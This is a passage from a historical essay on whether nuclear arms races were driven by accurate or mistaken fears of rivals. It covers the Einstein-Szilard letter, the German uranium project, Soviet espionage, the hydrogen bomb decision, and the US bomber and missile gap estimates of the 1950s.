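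0.51 × 0.75% ≈ 0.38%.

### What the letter contributed

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says "there is no doubt that the Einstein-Szilard letter was vital" and treats the Manhattan Project as its result. According to MIRI's summary of Grace's research, Szilard and Einstein alerted Roosevelt and prompted the creation of the committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the project's later acceleration. Wellerstein doubts that the date of the bomb would have changed much without the letter and the committee, though he calls this speculative and concedes that his interpretation is stronger than most historians'.

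Everyone agrees that the letter led to the committee, but Wellerstein expects that a similar body would soon have formed without it. This might have happened at the Naval Research Laboratory, which was already looking into uranium, and would certainly have happened by the time Bush's NDRC was running. The NDRC began in June 1940, eight months after Sachs saw Roosevelt. The letter therefore brought official interest forward by at most about eight months, and the government provided $6,000 in funding during that time.

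The carbon measurement at Columbia during those months kept the graphite reactor a viable option, and reactors of that type later made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. If the committee's money paid for the graphite, the measurement is the best evidence that the letter mattered. Still, the work had begun without the committee, and $3,200 was within private means. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from a friend for his neutron experiment the year before, and Einstein had already suggested private donors.

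The committee also kept scientists working on uranium. In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein conceded that some might have gone into other war work had nobody raised the uranium question with them. By the autumn of 1940 the chemist Harold Urey was working on separating uranium isotopes with centrifuges under a Navy contract, and research was spreading to a dozen universities and companies. When the British numbers arrived, some Americans were able to check them. Briggs also requested the Academy review, which had Compton and Lawrence thinking about uranium months before Oliphant arrived. In this way the committee contributed something to the 1941 decision, even though its own conclusions weighed against it.

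However, the committee was also an obstacle. Ord describes it as badly run and short of resources. Without it, the British would have had to send their report to someone else, who might have read it and passed it on. The letter may have slowed the bomb slightly by putting a cautious official in charge of the uranium work, though nobody can show that it did.

Ord gives Szilard "the largest role in getting US government involvement", but he also writes that the approach to Roosevelt secured only a quite limited commitment, and he credits Oliphant and Lawrence with the major one. His account mostly doesn't contradict Wellerstein's, because Szilard could have done the most to get the government interested while doing little to get it to build a bomb.

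A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose there is a 65% chance that the letter made no difference to the date of the bomb, a 15% chance that it gained three months through the reactor work, a 10% chance that it gained a year by keeping people on uranium, and a 10% chance that Briggs's committee cost two months. The expected acceleration is then

0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 12 − 0.10 × 2 = 1.45 months.

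The weights are guesses. Doubling the second one, to credit the committee's recruits more, gives 2.65 months, and it would take much less plausible weights to get years.

The letter became famous for other reasons. Wellerstein points out that the government slipped it into many early copies of the Smyth Report, the official history of the bomb programme. Readers could easily take the letter for the programme's start. Einstein's signature also helped to justify the bomb after its use, because he was the most admired scientist alive and a well-known pacifist.

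### How much earlier the bomb came

The British work mattered more to the American decision than the letter did. According to Ord, the Americans did not consider a fast-neutron uranium bomb for two years, until the British explained it to them. Wellerstein thinks that if the American effort had remained as it was under the Uranium Committee in early 1941, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

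The end of the war makes it hard to say how much later the bomb would have come. A programme that was six months behind in August 1945 would already have built its plants and spent most of its money, and its managers would surely have finished the bomb. A programme that started two years late would still have been building its plants when the war ended and would no longer have had an enemy. A delay at the start could therefore have led to a much longer one, perhaps even the decade that Belfield suggests.

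Belfield reasonably doubts that the United States would have paid for such an effort in peacetime, but a peacetime programme need not have cost $1.8 billion. The Manhattan Project pursued every promising method at once to save time. The plutonium plant at Hanford took only 20% of the budget, or about $370 million, and by 1941 American scientists already thought reactors were probably feasible. Governments would have wanted reactors for power and ship propulsion anyway, and a country with working reactors can make plutonium. The Soviet Union, Britain and France built bombs in peacetime, in 1949, 1952 and 1960, with smaller economies than America's. But they had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb worked, and the Soviets also had American designs from their spies, so these dates are not a reliable guide to when the United States would have built a bomb in peacetime.

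The bomb would plausibly have come three to ten years later if British and American scientists had not campaigned for it at all. Belfield's estimate of a decade is at the upper end of that range, and the letter that Sachs took to the White House accounts for almost none of the delay.

### Fear of Germany without the letter

Even if the letter mattered so little, fear of a German bomb might still have mattered a great deal, because the British shared that fear. In their memorandum, Frisch and Peierls argued that no shelter would protect people against such a weapon and that "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They therefore wanted Britain to start producing the bomb as soon and as fast as possible, even if it did not intend to attack with it. Frisch later explained that he had continued with the subject because there was a war on, the idea was fairly obvious,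 and some German scientists had very probably had it too.

He had no intelligence report and inferred a rival from the physics, reasoning that if two refugees could see how to make a bomb, so could the colleagues they had left behind. This kind of warning doesn't depend on what the enemy is actually doing, so the true state of the German project, which the next section describes, could not have refuted it in 1940.

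Yet fear alone led to very little funding. Einstein warned about Germany in August 1939 and again in March 1940, and the committee discussed the Berlin institute that April, but the government provided only $6,000 over those months. The biggest change between then and October 1941 was in estimates of the bomb's size and difficulty. Smyth attributes Bush's decision to push harder to the Academy's reports, the British reports and the urging of physicists, and does not mention fresh news from Germany. Other powers also had reason to fear an enemy bomb but did not make a comparable effort. Even the British, who were under direct attack, judged the job too big for them but practicable for the Americans.

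The effect of the war is also hard to separate from the effect of the fear of a German bomb. A government that expected to fight Germany would have wanted a weapon as powerful as thousands of tons of TNT even if it had been certain that the Germans had none. Frisch and Peierls would probably have done their calculation anyway, as a piece of physics. But the fear gave them a reason to take the result to a government at once and argue for immediate production, and it kept Szilard, Wigner and others working on uranium through two discouraging years. It's fair to conclude that fear of Germany did far more than Einstein's letter to bring the bomb forward, but only after somebody had shown that the bomb was small enough to build.

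The same fear also caused delay. It gave Frisch and Peierls good reason not to publish their calculation, which American physicists would otherwise have read in 1940. Instead the calculation went through a secret British committee and into Briggs's files, and about a year and a half passed before it changed American policy.

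## From the German bomb that did not exist to the hydrogen bomb, 1942 to 1955

In the summer of 1942, American officials were preparing to build factories for an atomic bomb, but German officials had just decided not to build one. The German Army had begun uranium research in 1939 and at first gave it more support than Roosevelt's committee gave American research.

### Why Germany did not try

Within weeks of the outbreak of war, German Army Ordnance drafted Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading theoretical physicist, and several colleagues to find out whether a nuclear bomb was possible. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016), Heisenberg had concluded by 1941 that it was possible in principle, using either uranium-235 or plutonium from a reactor. But he expected both routes to take many years and to be beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably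 its enemies' too. On 1 October 1941 he wrote to a friend that the idea of large-scale destruction by atomic energy was "imagination run wild", except perhaps in the distant future. Eight days later, Roosevelt agreed to expand American work on a bomb.

The German government accepted Heisenberg's judgement. His meeting with armaments minister Albert Speer in June 1942 only confirmed an earlier decision, according to the biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, and Wernher von Braun's rockets had priority. Speer agreed to support a small reactor as a possible source of electricity. Belfield adds in *Are you really in a race?* that Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that arms factories needed the workers and raw materials. He also reports that Heisenberg couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not set the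 atmosphere on fire. American physicists had the same worry that summer, but became convinced after further calculations that it could not happen.

Germany could have afforded to try. By Ord's account, it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. It was much shorter of first-rate scientists than of money. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won Nobel Prizes, or later did, left soon after Hitler came to power. Those who stayed still did well for a while. By April 1942 they had thought of a plutonium bomb and built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, a result the Americans reached three months later. Heisenberg later realised that this result would have justified asking for a much larger programme, but the physicists did not ask. They then had an accident with the prototype. They had also wrongly rejected graphite,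 so they needed heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. No German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction.

Gottstein worked under Heisenberg for many years after the war and relies partly on what Heisenberg told him. He rejects the stories that Heisenberg sabotaged the bomb for moral reasons and that he tried to build one and failed. He thinks the project ended because a bomb seemed slow and expensive to build and useless for winning the war. But he also writes that Heisenberg refrained from calculating a precise critical mass for uranium-235, so German officials had no estimate as encouraging as the low British one.

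Heisenberg may have accidentally made the Allies more afraid. In September 1941 he visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. By his own account, he wanted to ask whether the world's few nuclear physicists might agree not to build atomic weapons. He spoke vaguely because telling Bohr about the German project could have put his life at risk, and Bohr broke off the conversation once he grasped that Heisenberg thought a bomb was feasible. In letters drafted many years later and never sent, Bohr recalled getting the impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. If Heisenberg remembered his purpose correctly, Bohr mistook a warning about the danger of these weapons for a warning that Germany was building them.

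### What the Allies knew

Fear of Germany among American scientists peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States expected to have any. Compton had no access to intelligence about German work. Like Frisch before him, he assumed that German physicists were as clever as his colleagues and had started earlier.

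By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was not making a serious attempt to build an atomic bomb. The British had an informant in German scientific publishing, they could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of factories on the necessary scale. General Groves replied in January 1944 that this evidence was indirect and negative, and that he could not disregard a German bomb while any definite possibility of one remained.

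An illustrative calculation shows how much such evidence is worth. Suppose that an official first thinks there is a 30% chance of a large German programme, and that British agents would have missed such a programme one time in five. After they report finding nothing, the chance is

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 8%.

The report should greatly reduce his fear, but if he thinks a German monopoly on the bomb would be a catastrophe, an 8% risk may still be reason enough to carry on. Groves went further and in effect asked for proof that the risk was zero, which no intelligence service could have given him before Germany was occupied.

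The size of the American effort was further evidence that Germany had no comparable project. By June 1944 the effort employed about 125,000 people, and Germany could hardly have hidden anything similar under Allied bombing. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, but in June he spoke of the race to some of the same men in the past tense.

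Ord finds it surprising that the Americans and British spied so little on the programme they feared, especially given their efforts to sabotage its heavy water. The main search began only after the Normandy landings, when scientists and intelligence officers of the Alsos mission followed the troops into German laboratories. They seized papers, questioned physicists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the following spring. On 23 April 1945 an American team reached Heisenberg's last laboratory, at Haigerloch, and found a small test reactor that had never gone critical.

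Preston (2017) writes that the Allies did not know until shortly before Germany surrendered that there was no threat of a German bomb, and that this uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove them to build their own. This is fair if "know" means "know for certain", but a year and a half before the surrender, when the Manhattan Project still had most of its money to spend, officials already had good reason to think a German bomb unlikely.

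### The scientist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, to help deter Hitler. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he wrote in 1985, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words. He was shocked because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. He stayed for several more months, and the biographical study *Joseph Rotblat* quotes his explanation that the Germans might still have found a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

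The physicist John Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat had asked others why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that even these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Richard Feynman, who had also been at Los Alamos, said in an interview late in his life that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined (Byers 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*).

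Secrecy explains some of this. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Rotblat's superior a file that falsely accused Rotblat of spying, then forbade Rotblat to give his reasons for leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Belfield quotes a claim that officials threatened to deport him, but Rotblat's account of the episode does not mention this. But everyone at Los Alamos could learn from the news that Germany was losing and, in May 1945, that it had surrendered.

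The officials in charge had for some time had reasons besides Germany to build the bomb. Byers cites the minutes of a May 1943 meeting at which the Military Policy Committee, which supervised the project, favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target. The members thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from the bomb if it failed to explode. In March 1945 Groves recorded his agreement with a War Department official that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. He also worried that the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work would suffer if the government then declined to use the bomb.

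### The protests of 1945

Many scientists had begun to fear another race, this time with the Soviet Union. Bohr proposed in 1944 that the Allies tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, so that the powers could agree on international control. Roosevelt listened sympathetically and sent him to Winston Churchill, who angrily refused. That September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to put Bohr under surveillance.

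Szilard tried next, in March 1945, with a memorandum warning Roosevelt that an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities and set them off later. Einstein wrote asking Roosevelt to see Szilard, but the letter was still unopened on Roosevelt's desk when he died on 12 April. Szilard then took his case to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. As Szilard remembered it, Byrnes thought American possession of the bomb would make the Soviets "more manageable" in Eastern Europe.

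A group at the University of Chicago under the physicist James Franck put the argument more formally on 11 June. The Franck Report opposed a surprise attack on Japan because it would "precipitate the race of armaments" and make an agreement on control harder to reach. The group wanted to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. The report reached Stimson with a covering memorandum from Compton, who promised that the government's panel of scientists would consider the matter. Four days later the panel (Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer) answered that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

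In July Szilard organised a petition asking President Harry Truman not to attack Japan until he had made the peace terms public and given it a chance to surrender. The final version had 70 signatures. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Edward Teller meant to collect more signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Groves received the petition through official channels and held it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Ord and Belfield both say that Byrnes blocked the petition, but according to the museum, he turned away the earlier memorandum, not the petition.

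The same physicists had been far more persuasive a few years earlier. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, summarises a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, who infer from these failures that experts with access to leaders still cannot reliably influence a decision. One reader replied that officials treated the physicists as experts on building the bomb but not on how to use it, and Langosco agreed that it helps when scientists recommend something the government already wants. This fits the events, since in 1941 physicists offered a powerful weapon to a country preparing for war, while in 1945 they asked a country at war to hold one back.

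### Einstein's regret and the case for racing

Einstein told *Newsweek* in March 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing." He may have had less to regret than he thought, because his letter to Roosevelt probably did little to speed up the American bomb.

Ord defends the scientists who wanted to race Germany. He considers the German threat serious even in hindsight, because Germany had an early start and enough industry. Signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme, so racing probably made a German bomb more likely. But the scientists mainly feared that Hitler would be the only one with a bomb, and an Allied bomb protected against that. Christian Ruhl, of the charitable organisation Founders Pledge, thought the risk of Hitler getting the bomb first justified the race, and he suspects that Belfield's essay relies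 on hindsight.

Belfield does not dispute the early decisions. He argues that accurate information would have been valuable in 1942 or 1943, and that good information in 1944 did not stop the project. Ord's and Ruhl's argument is convincing for the early years, but it weakens as a German bomb becomes less likely and no longer applies after May 1945. After that, anyone who wanted to finish the bomb needed another reason, such as the war with Japan or the balance of power with the Soviet Union.

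### How the American programme alarmed the Soviets

In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, wrote to Joseph Stalin urging him to start building an atomic bomb without delay. Two years earlier Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own. When Flerov went to a university library to see how foreign physicists had responded, he found nothing. American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and the field's leading physicists no longer published in them. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, when the Americans began to withhold papers, but Flerov's letter came two years later.

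Szilard had campaigned for this silence, and it did keep useful results from Germany. But an attentive reader could also infer from it that the subject had become important. Flerov did, and he used the silence, which had resulted from warnings about the hazard, as evidence to warn about a rival.

Flerov's letter may have made little difference. It is not certain that Stalin ever read it, and the Soviet government already had better evidence. John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, had delivered a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. By early 1942 other agents had reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. In September 1942 the Soviets restarted their uranium research, most of which they had suspended during the German invasion. Without the letter, the spies' reports would probably have led to the same decision within months.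 In 1943 the programme still had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

Espionage did more to speed up the Soviet bomb project than to start it. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors with uranium mixed evenly through the material that slows the neutrons, and calculated that these would need enriched uranium. In March 1943 they learned from spies that British and American reactors could run on natural uranium. They almost immediately found the better arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice. The spies also reported that such reactors would make plutonium for bombs. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years.

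The first release of the Smyth Report contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which a fission product absorbs so many neutrons that it can stop a reactor. The American government removed the sentence from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

Then Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, which removed the risk that a huge investment might produce nothing. It also showed that a country the Soviets increasingly distrusted had the weapon and would use it. Within two weeks Stalin had set up a special committee under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, with first claim on people and materials. Uranium that Soviet troops had taken from Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium-producing reactor forward by about another year. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

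The Soviets would surely have taken longer to build a bomb without the American one. They had an official nuclear programme from 1939, and their physicists had worked out on their own that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons. But a country devastated by war would have found it hard to justify such spending on a weapon nobody had shown to be possible. The American programme probably saved them several years, more than the one or two usually credited to spying, because it also showed them that a bomb was possible and gave them a reason to build one.

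### An estimate that erred the other way

After overestimating Germany's progress toward a bomb, American officials underestimated the Soviet Union's. Groves said the Soviets would need twenty years to get one. He and others put too much trust in secrecy and in their control of about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. In July 1949 American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. The Central Intelligence Agency repeated those dates in a report of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviets had tested their first bomb.

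Many scientists had guessed more accurately. The Franck Report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviets took four.

Underestimating the Soviet programme reduced the pressure for a larger weapon for a while, but it also made the Soviet test much more alarming. Officials had expected a Soviet bomb in 1953, and it came in 1949. Having misjudged that programme so badly, they could not be confident that they were ahead on the next weapon.

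### The argument over the hydrogen bomb

The next weapon was the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which releases energy by fusing light nuclei together. Teller and others had discussed it since 1942. Fusion needs enormous heat, so the weapon uses a fission bomb to ignite the fuel. A designer can't make a fission bomb very large, because its parts must stay below the critical mass until firing. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so the explosion can be almost as large as the designer wants.

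The first American test, in 1952, released about 10.4 million tons of TNT equivalent, some 800 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so the damage reached about

∛800 ≈ 9.3

times as far, over an area about 86 times as large. One such bomb could destroy any city on earth.

After the Soviet test, Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an all-out effort to build the Super. Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied for it too. They argued that the Soviets could probably make one and might already be trying, and that the United States would be in terrible danger if only the Soviets had one. Strauss told Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds.

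The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice. The eight members who met at the end of October 1949 unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although they gave it a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of them, including Conant, wrote that the country should never produce such a weapon, because its main use would be to kill civilians on a vast scale. They did not expect an American programme to deter a Soviet one, and they thought the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets used the weapon. They also thought that the United States might help limit war by setting an example and not building it.

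Fermi and Rabi, the other two members, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but tied American restraint to a proposal that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one. They thought a pledge could work even without inspectors, because nobody could be sure the weapon would work without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test.

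Truman decided against the committee on 31 January 1950, after meeting his three advisers on the question for only a few minutes. According to a later account, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. He announced the same day that work on the bomb would continue. His question was about Soviet capability, and nobody in the room had firm evidence of what the Soviets were actually doing. Belfield points out that several leading opponents of the bomb then worked on it themselves.

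### Whether restraint would have been matched

This time the feared programme, the Soviet one, existed. Soviet physicists proposed work on a fusion weapon in 1946. In 1948, after Fuchs supplied information on the American research, the Soviet government set up a second group under Igor Tamm. By the end of that year one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, had proposed a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. All this happened before the American committee met. Ruhl mentions thermonuclear weapons as a race in which people judged their rival accurately or even underestimated it.

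The chain of influence still ran partly from west to east. Wartime American work on the Super had given Fuchs something to report, and his reports encouraged the Soviet effort that Strauss and Teller later feared. Some of his information was misleading, because the design he described did not work. The Americans discovered this in 1950, after Truman's order. Early in 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. The tests then followed quickly:

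| Date | Country | Device | Energy in tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | First two-stage device, too bulky for an aircraft | 10.4 million |
| November 1952 | United States | Bomb powered by fission alone | 500,000 |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Sakharov's layered bomb, with most of its energy from fission | 400,000 |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Two-stage bomb with lithium fuel | 15 million |
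| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet two-stage bomb | 1.6 million |

Sakharov later doubted that the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have taken it for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead either way. His opinion carries weight because he worked on the Soviet programme, though he was not in Stalin's confidence. Stalin's government would almost certainly have continued its research.

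However, Fermi and Rabi needed the Soviets only to refrain from testing, which was easier to check than a halt to research. Stalin's death in March 1953, five months before the first Soviet test of a fusion device, might also have helped. Nobody knows how his successors would have answered, because the United States never made the offer.

Suppose the United States had waited until the Soviet test of August 1953 to start work on the hydrogen bomb. At its actual pace of 33 months from Truman's order to the first test, it would have tested in May 1956, six months after the Soviet two-stage bomb. But the Americans spent more than a year of those 33 months on the wrong design. If ordinary research had already led them to the right one, they would have needed only the 20 months that passed between Teller and Ulam's idea and the test. They would then have tested in April 1955, seven months ahead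 of the Soviets. The physicist Herbert York, who ran the second American weapons laboratory in the 1950s, similarly argued that his country could have waited without falling dangerously behind. The United States would have had hundreds of atomic bombs in the meantime, and the fission bomb it tested in November 1952 was already more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953.

By this estimate, Truman's order brought the American hydrogen bomb forward by about two and a half to three and a half years. It may also have sped up the Soviet program. The Soviets turned to a two-stage design early in 1954, after American tests had shown that far larger explosions were possible than Sakharov's layered bomb could produce. Without that example, they might have kept improving the layered bomb for longer, and the United States could have waited with less risk.

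## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1954 to 1962

Hydrogen bombs threatened the United States only if the Soviet Union could deliver them, so American analysts spent much of the 1950s trying to count Soviet bombers and missiles. They overestimated both. The Air Force and its allies in Congress used their forecasts to argue for more American bombers and missiles.

At the May Day parade of 1954 the Soviets showed a single M-4 "Bison", a four-engined jet bomber that looked comparable to the American B-52. A year later observers saw ten Bisons rehearsing at once. CIA officials concluded in the briefing *May Day* (1955) that the Soviet programme was much further along than they had thought. According to the CIA history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets flew the same ten aircraft past the stand that year in different formations, so that there seemed to be at least 20. Analysts allowed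 for aircraft under repair and assumed there might be 40 in all.

They went on to forecast about 800 Soviet heavy bombers by mid-1960. CIA officials admitted in *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) that by May 1957 the Soviets probably had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, their other heavy bomber, in service. The forecast for that summer had been about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears, roughly three times as many in total. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all.

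Belfield counts the bomber gap as a mistaken race, in which the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. But most of those were medium bombers such as the B-47, which the Air Force had begun to deploy in 1953, before the Moscow displays. In 1956, Congress did give the Air Force nearly a billion dollars more than President Dwight Eisenhower had asked for. That July, U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The photographs showed no Bisons, which helped Eisenhower turn down requests for still more B-52s. The scare probably led the United States to buy some B-52s sooner, but the aircraft was already in service.

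Howard Stoertz, who joined the CIA's estimating staff in 1956, recalled in an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that the expected bombers were not appearing just as evidence of Soviet missiles was growing.

### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. On 4 October it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* describes a psychological shock to the American public. Intelligence analysts had expected the first usable Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. They now expected them between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*.

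The analysts' worst fear was a surprise attack on the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which kept America's bombers on a limited number of unprotected bases. Suppose there are 60 bases and each missile has a 50% chance of reaching and destroying its target. Five missiles aimed at one base would leave it standing with probability

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%,

so an attacker who wants this degree of certainty needs 300 missiles. If each missile has an 80% chance, two per base leave only 0.2² = 4%, and 120 missiles are enough. The American intelligence agencies made calculations of this kind for *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, their estimate of August 1960. The answers varied so much with the assumptions that the agencies could not use them to judge how many missiles the Soviets wanted.

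Eisenhower had asked a committee under Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped to found the RAND Corporation, to study civil defence, but the committee went well beyond that subject. The Gaither Report, which Eisenhower received on 7 November 1957, four days after the launch of Sputnik 2, warned that Soviet missiles might leave SAC almost defenceless by 1959. It recommended raising the planned American force from 80 ICBMs to 600. Eisenhower rejected much of its advice, but the press soon reported on it.

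The first full estimate after Sputnik, *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957), seemed to support the committee. The agencies wrote that the Soviet effort had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash programme. They thought that once the Soviets had ten ICBMs, they could have 100 in about a year and 500 in two or three years. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958) repeated these intervals and put the 500 in 1961 or 1962. In a footnote, the agencies said they had picked the numbers arbitrarily to measure what Soviet industry could do, and were not estimating what the Soviets would want. A reader who missed the footnote could easily take the 500 for a prediction.

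### Ellsberg at RAND

Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist, spent that summer at RAND, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. He had written an essay against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy, and he later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In the memoir that *Are you really in a race?* quotes, he describes colleagues who were obsessed with preventing a surprise attack and believed they were working to save the world. He read secret studies for seventy hours a week. He and another economist in his late twenties did not join RAND's generous pension scheme, because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

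Ellsberg remembered predictions of several hundred Soviet ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959, and of thousands in the 1960s. The agencies' joint estimate of August 1958 was lower. They allowed for fewer than 100 by the end of 1959. Ellsberg may have been remembering figures from the Air Force, whose intelligence officers regularly gave the highest estimates.

### Looking for the missiles

In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts at first accepted this as fact. The test record was evidence against it. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), describes a panel of outside missile experts who had counted ten Soviet tests by November 1958 and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been only 15, and it concluded that the pace was "deliberate".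 The intelligence agencies agreed, and wrote in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* that the Soviet effort was not a crash programme, though they still expected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented because he thought the Soviets wanted decisive military superiority.

The lower forecast aroused suspicion in Congress. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had said in January 1960 that there was no missile gap, because analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. At a Senate hearing a week later, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the standard had changed. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, replied that his analysts had better evidence as well as a new method. Dulles left angry and ordered a more intensive search.

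By April a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts also estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might require up to half a million construction workers, and they could find no trace of such a workforce. The Air Force answered that the sites were there and the agencies had missed them. This was hard to refute because the U-2 had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites, and the flights over their territory ended.

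In August the agencies could not agree on a single forecast, so they set out three possible Soviet programmes with 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963, and Dulles chose the one with 400. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his presidential campaign that autumn, and whatever his motives, the official estimates gave him grounds to do so. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 150 launchers by the following summer. *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958) records an American plan for 80 ICBMs by then.

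Evidence about the size of the Soviet missile force came from several sources in 1960 and 1961. The new Corona satellites returned their first usable film in August 1960. In October a new Soviet missile exploded on its pad and killed the commander of the rocket forces. Analysts gradually realised from the accident that the Soviets were replacing their first ICBM. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. Satellite photographs taken in June and July showed missile sites still under construction. In September *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the agencies' estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers.

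The table compares the forecasts with the launcher counts that analysts later established. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*.

| Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, main estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
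| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| **Later count** | **4** | **91** |

The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, consistently made the most accurate estimates of Soviet missile numbers until September 1961, when the main estimate correctly predicted the number for 1963.

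### Four missiles against forty

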